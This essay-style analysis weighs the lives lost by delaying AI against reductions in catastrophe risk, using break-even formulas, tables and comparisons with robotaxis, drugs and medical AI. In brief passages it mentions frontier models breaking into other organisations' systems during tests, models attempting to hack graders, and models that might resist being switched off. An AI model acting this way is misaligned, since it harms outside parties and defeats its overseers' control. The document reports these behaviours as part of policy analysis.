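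Nobody has measured how much waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe the way Waymo and the insurers measure crashes, and it may be impossible. Cars crash often enough for anyone to compare rates, but a catastrophe from superintelligence has never happened and would happen only once. Telling a 20 percent risk from an 18 percent risk by counting failures would take thousands of launches. Embedded evaluators could instead count smaller incidents, such as attempts to hack a grader or break into outside systems, and see whether they become rarer for a given amount of work. This would be better than guessing, but it wouldn't show how many small incidents correspond to one catastrophe. For road accidents, the ratio of serious injuries to deaths is roughly known.

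However, safety work can justify a delay even if it reduces risk fairly slowly. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and developers delay launch by two years. If AI would have prevented every death in that time, as Barnett assumes, the delay breaks even when safety work removes a little over 4 percent of the remaining risk each year. If AI would eventually prevent 48 percent of deaths, as in the middle case for new cures, about 2 percent a year is enough. Most of the rates Binder and Bostrom assume are higher than that, so the delay would be worthwhile on their assumptions.

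## When a calculation made for driving can be used for AI

A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis can get a fair estimate of how many people a delay would kill by comparing their crash rate with that of human drivers and multiplying the difference by miles driven. It doesn't have to guess how quickly safety research lowers the risk of human extinction, because robotaxis can't cause it. In the Washington Examiner, Frazier and Thierer ask lawmakers to apply the lesson of driverless cars to AI in general. How well it applies depends on how closely a particular AI system resembles a car in these respects.

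### Five conditions

A delay calculation is reliable under these conditions:

1. Somebody counts the deaths that the technology is meant to prevent, so the baseline toll is known.
2. Researchers have measured how much the technology reduces that toll.
3. The harm it can do has a limit and shows up early, while few people are exposed.
4. People can reverse the decision if it turns out badly.
5. The harm stays within the activity, so it falls on those who ride in the car, take the drug or attend the screening, and on people close by.

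The standard formula takes its numbers from the toll and the measured effect. The conditions on harm and reversal are why it can omit a term for disaster, as it could for Gieringer's drugs.

| Technology | Is the toll known? | Is the effect measured? | Is the harm limited and visible early? | Can people reverse the decision? | Does the harm stay confined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi service | Yes | For injuries, but not yet for deaths | Mostly, except for faults that a whole fleet shares | Yes | Mostly, to people on the road |
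| New drug | Yes | Yes, after a good trial | Mostly, though some harms take years to appear | Yes, for future patients | Yes, to patients and unborn children |
| AI screening tool | Yes | For cancers found, but not for deaths | Mostly, though missed cancers can take years to surface | Yes | Yes, to people who attend |
| Specialised biology model | Yes, for each disease | Rarely | Not if it can help to design a pathogen | Only while the developer controls every copy | Not if a pathogen spreads |
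| General frontier model | Only as the total of all deaths | No | No | Perhaps not, once copies spread or it can resist | No |

Robotaxis, drugs and screening tools come close enough to meeting the conditions. Where they fall short, a wider range of estimates can usually account for the shortfall, as in the estimate of breast cancer deaths that a year without AI screening might cause.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is hard to turn into a weapon by itself, but a model that could design a working virus would be far more dangerous. Bostrom warns that specialised AI could spread the ability to make new and more lethal bioweapons. An epidemic would kill people who had nothing to do with the research. A calculation that only weighed the patients saved by a model's drugs against the side effects of those drugs would leave out these deaths.

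The driving calculation fits frontier models worst, because the harm they cause can spread outside even the developer's own test environment. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests.

The lesson of driverless cars would therefore apply quite well to a state law that delayed a tested screening tool. It applies least to state laws on how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models, yet preventing such laws is Frazier and Thierer's "obvious place to start."

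Barnett also extends RAND's argument about learning. He points out that planes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He thinks AI works the same way, and cites how much better language models have become at doing what users want and keeping to their safety guidelines. This is good evidence about everyday faults, such as bad medical advice. But the argument depends on accidents being limited in size, as when a falling lift kills only the people in or under it and engineers elsewhere can learn from the accident. The catastrophe people fear from frontier AI would be far larger.

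### One fault in every car

Self-driving cars could also cause many deaths at once, because a faulty update or a successful hack could affect every car in a fleet. Today the damage would be limited, because Waymo has fewer than 4,000 cars. To do a tenth of all American driving, robotaxis would need about 6.4 million cars, if each drove 1,000 miles a week as they do now. If a fault or a hijacker made one car in a hundred kill somebody, about 64,000 people would die. A fleet of that size would save about 2,930 lives a year if it were 80 percent safer than human drivers, so one such disaster every 22 years would cancel the benefit.

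Waymo's crash record can't rule this out, because it is very weak evidence about an event that might happen once in twenty years and hit every city at once.

Sam Schwartz, whose team retracted its New York safety comparison, co-wrote *Autokill*, a novel in which terrorists hijack automated vehicles and murder thousands of people. Nessen reports that Schwartz thinks such an attack would obviously appeal to terrorists because they would not have to sacrifice themselves. An estimate of how many lives a large fleet would save should subtract something for this possibility, although the novel is not evidence that an attack is likely, and Schwartz also said he felt completely safe in Waymo's cars.

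Some precautions would hardly delay the cars. A company can send each update to 1 percent of its fleet and wait a few days before sending it to the rest. It can also fit its cars with an emergency stop that works independently of the driving software. Gradual updates guard against mistakes better than against hijackers, who wouldn't have to release their changes gradually.

If a fleet-wide failure killed 64,000 people, the country could still switch the cars off the next day. A calculation for driving can therefore include such a failure as one more term, with a rough guess at its size. For frontier AI, the corresponding term can outweigh all the others.

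### How much must a delay reduce the risk?

The break-even risk reduction brings that term into the calculation. Let *D* be the number of deaths in the world each year, *N* the number of people alive, *s* the avertable share and *t* the length of the delay in years. The delay leads to *D* × *s* × *t* deaths. If it lowers the catastrophe probability by *Δ*, it saves *Δ* × *N* lives on average. The two are equal when

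*Δ* = (*D* / *N*) × *s* × *t*

Each year 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die, so *D*/*N* is 0.76 percent. That is the largest share of those alive that a one-year delay could kill, and it would kill that many only if AI would have prevented every death. If AI would have prevented a tenth of them, the delay saves lives overall when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.08 percentage points, or one chance in 1,300.

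| Avertable share | Deaths from a one-year delay | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 62,000 | 0.0008 points |
| 5% | 3.1 million | 0.04 points |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 0.08 points |
| 48% | 30 million | 0.36 points |
| 100% | 62 million | 0.76 points |

The shares of 0.1 and 5 percent are the low and high estimates for AI's first five years in medicine. The 48 percent figure is the eventual share in the middle case for new cures, and it applies if the setback is permanent.

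The result may need to be multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds, as in Bostrom's model. At a 20 percent risk of failure, 0.08 points becomes 0.06. The formula also assumes that a catastrophe would kill everyone. If it would kill half of humanity, a delay has to lower its probability by twice as much.

Delay is much easier to justify if AI would prevent a smaller share of deaths. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 2 percent, a year's delay must remove 38 percent of that risk to be justified if AI would have prevented every death, but only about 4 percent if it would have prevented a tenth of them. Barnett could still reject the delay in the second case because he thinks waiting would barely reduce the risk.

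### Counting years instead of lives

The break-even figure in life-years is the figure in deaths multiplied by the years lost by each person who dies waiting, then divided by the years lost by each person the catastrophe kills. The table assumes that curing a disease gives a patient ten more years, which is a guess. The figures of 40 and 1,400 years are Bostrom's.

| What AI medicine achieves | Avertable share | Years lost per death during the delay | Years lost per death in a catastrophe | Break-even for one year |
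|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cures some diseases | 10% | 10 | 40 | 0.02 points |
| Cures most major diseases | 48% | 10 | 40 | 0.09 points |
| Ends ageing for everyone | 100% | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0.76 points |

Radical life extension raises the bar because it would save nearly everyone who is dying and give an 85-year-old as much to lose as a child. The increase has a limit, though. Counting 1,400 years for each person who dies waiting but only 40 for each victim of a catastrophe would put the bar at 26 points a year, but this would be a mistake because the victims would miss the cure too.

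Even a small chance of ending ageing matters a lot. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of ending it and a 90 percent chance of only curing some diseases. The threshold is then 0.14 points if we count lives and 0.61 points if we count years. Anyone who relies on the higher figure should say how likely they think a cure for ageing is.

### What people say they would accept

Published arguments imply very different trade-offs. Some count only people now alive, and others count humanity's survival or its whole future.

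| Argument | Fall in risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic 2026 model, at a 50% risk | 1.2 points |
| Barnett's arithmetic | 0.83 points |
| Binder's model, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | just under 0.1 points |
| Bostrom's 2003 argument about future generations | 0.0000001 points |

Binder's figure is close to the 0.08 points above only by coincidence, because the model leaves out deaths short of extinction. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder is still surprised at how easily launching AGI at a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

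People also disagree about what ordinary values imply. In an online debate about accelerating AI, one participant would accept about 0.1 percentage points of risk to gain a year, mainly because other dangers might arise during the wait, but only 0.002 points without those dangers. Another doubted that any government would knowingly accept a 0.1 percent risk of extinction to get AGI a year sooner, and put society's limit nearer 0.01 points. A third thought common sense would accept closer to a full point, since countries spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction.

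Health spending shows that people care about living longer, but it is weak evidence for a trade-off as high as one point, because most of it pays for treatments that put nobody else at risk. A small budget for preventing extinction also doesn't show that voters would accept the danger if asked directly. The participant who proposed 0.1 points replied that most people care more about children growing up than about the old living to 130. If so, a calculation that counts every death equally sets the acceptable risk too high.

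### An AI that only cured cancer

All these figures come from treating AI as one thing that arrives early or late. The computer scientist Emma Pierson separates the medicine she wants from the rest of AI in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026). She is 35 and carries a mutation that raises the risk of breast cancer to one in four by age 40, and surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier. She hopes new models will disappoint, even though Dario Amodei, once her mentor, wrote in 2024 that AI could reduce cancer deaths by 95 percent.

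Pierson doubts that a cure will come soon, because cancer data are limited and trials can't run at the speed of a computer. But she writes that she "would cheer for" the arrival of powerful AI if it did nothing except cure cancer. She worries that its effects will be much broader and that institutions aren't ready for them. According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she would accept a longer wait for medical gains so that society has time to deal with problems such as job losses, inequality, surveillance and warfare.

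The break-even formula leaves out most of these reasons because it counts only deaths. Someone who wants faster AI development can object that losing a job isn't comparable to dying of cancer. Pierson's answer carries unusual weight because she accepts a higher risk of cancer for herself. But she can't accept that risk for other patients, and someone with a year to live might reasonably choose differently.

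Her essay also describes an attempt to separate a model's useful abilities from its dangerous ones. Anthropic feared that people would use its Fable 5 model to develop bioweapons, so it temporarily blocked the model from answering most basic biology questions. The block made Fable 5 far less useful for cancer research than weaker, older models. A more precise filter might do better, but medicine and weapons research rely on much of the same biology.

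### Can medical AI go ahead without general AI?

People who promise that AI will cure cancer mean different kinds of AI. Demsas (2026) explains in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* that Demis Hassabis has in mind tools like AlphaFold that speed up the search for drugs, while Amodei is counting on models that build better models until one can solve almost anything. Slowing the development of general models would delay Amodei's route much more than Hassabis's.

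Javorsky's plan in *How AI Can, and Can’t, Cure Cancer* would first fund tools that experts already apply to specific problems with good data, such as finding targets for new drugs. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, Tristan Harris, whose mother died of cancer, says the "invisible graveyard" argument gets its force from the promise of a cure, and questions whether superintelligence could deliver one.

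Barnett thinks narrow tools can't replace general ones. He expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general-purpose agents that can take over many kinds of work. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 wouldn't have produced MRI scanners, because they also required new industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. He concludes that better medical AI alone won't cure cancer or reverse ageing. He also thinks nobody can remove the danger of general agents without making them less useful, because "their utility is precisely what makes them risky".

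The MRI example is a good reason to think general AI would eventually do more for medicine than narrow tools. But it also counts against Barnett's own estimate of the deaths from delay, because new industries take years to build.

Pierson's essay also gives Barnett some support. She counts the chatbots that assist scientists among the AI that already helps medicine. Her students used to write their own code to analyse medical data, and now they describe what they want in plain English. A world with only narrow medical tools would lack this help. However, slowing the development of new general models needn't take away the existing ones, which Pierson thinks researchers haven't yet fully used.

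Medical and general AI also share chips. In the comments on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, one writer argues that limiting the supply of GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI, would slow robotics too, though less severely, because a lack of data holds robotics back more than a lack of computing power. Cancer research is probably similar.

How much a rule restricting AI would harm medicine depends on what the rule limits. DeepMind trained the 2020 version of AlphaFold for a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 GPUs, a tiny fraction of the computing power a frontier model needs. A limit on the size of a single training run could leave tools like AlphaFold unaffected, while a limit on chip production would make them more expensive to build.

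*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also treat AI as a technology like electricity, and reject the view of it as a potentially superintelligent species. If they are right, AI can do great harm but probably not end humanity, and a calculation like RAND's becomes much more suitable. If superintelligence is possible, the comparison understates the danger, since electricity could not have killed everyone. The comparison also overstates what a slowdown would take away. A slowdown that limited only new frontier models would let people keep using the old ones, much as a limit on the size of new generators would have let electricians go on wiring houses.

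The formula can show how much this separation matters. Suppose AI would eventually prevent 48 percent of deaths, and that narrow tools and existing general models could deliver half of this benefit on time. Delaying new general models by a year would then have to lower the catastrophe probability by 0.18 percentage points instead of 0.36. If the narrow tools and existing models could deliver only a tenth of the benefit, which is closer to Barnett's view, the figure would be 0.33 points.

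Success with specialised medical AI would also make a longer wait more attractive. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years, without AGI. It might then make sense to launch superintelligence 50 years from now, because people would face less risk of death over the whole wait than they face over ten years today. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away, so it may come too late to affect a launch in the next few years.
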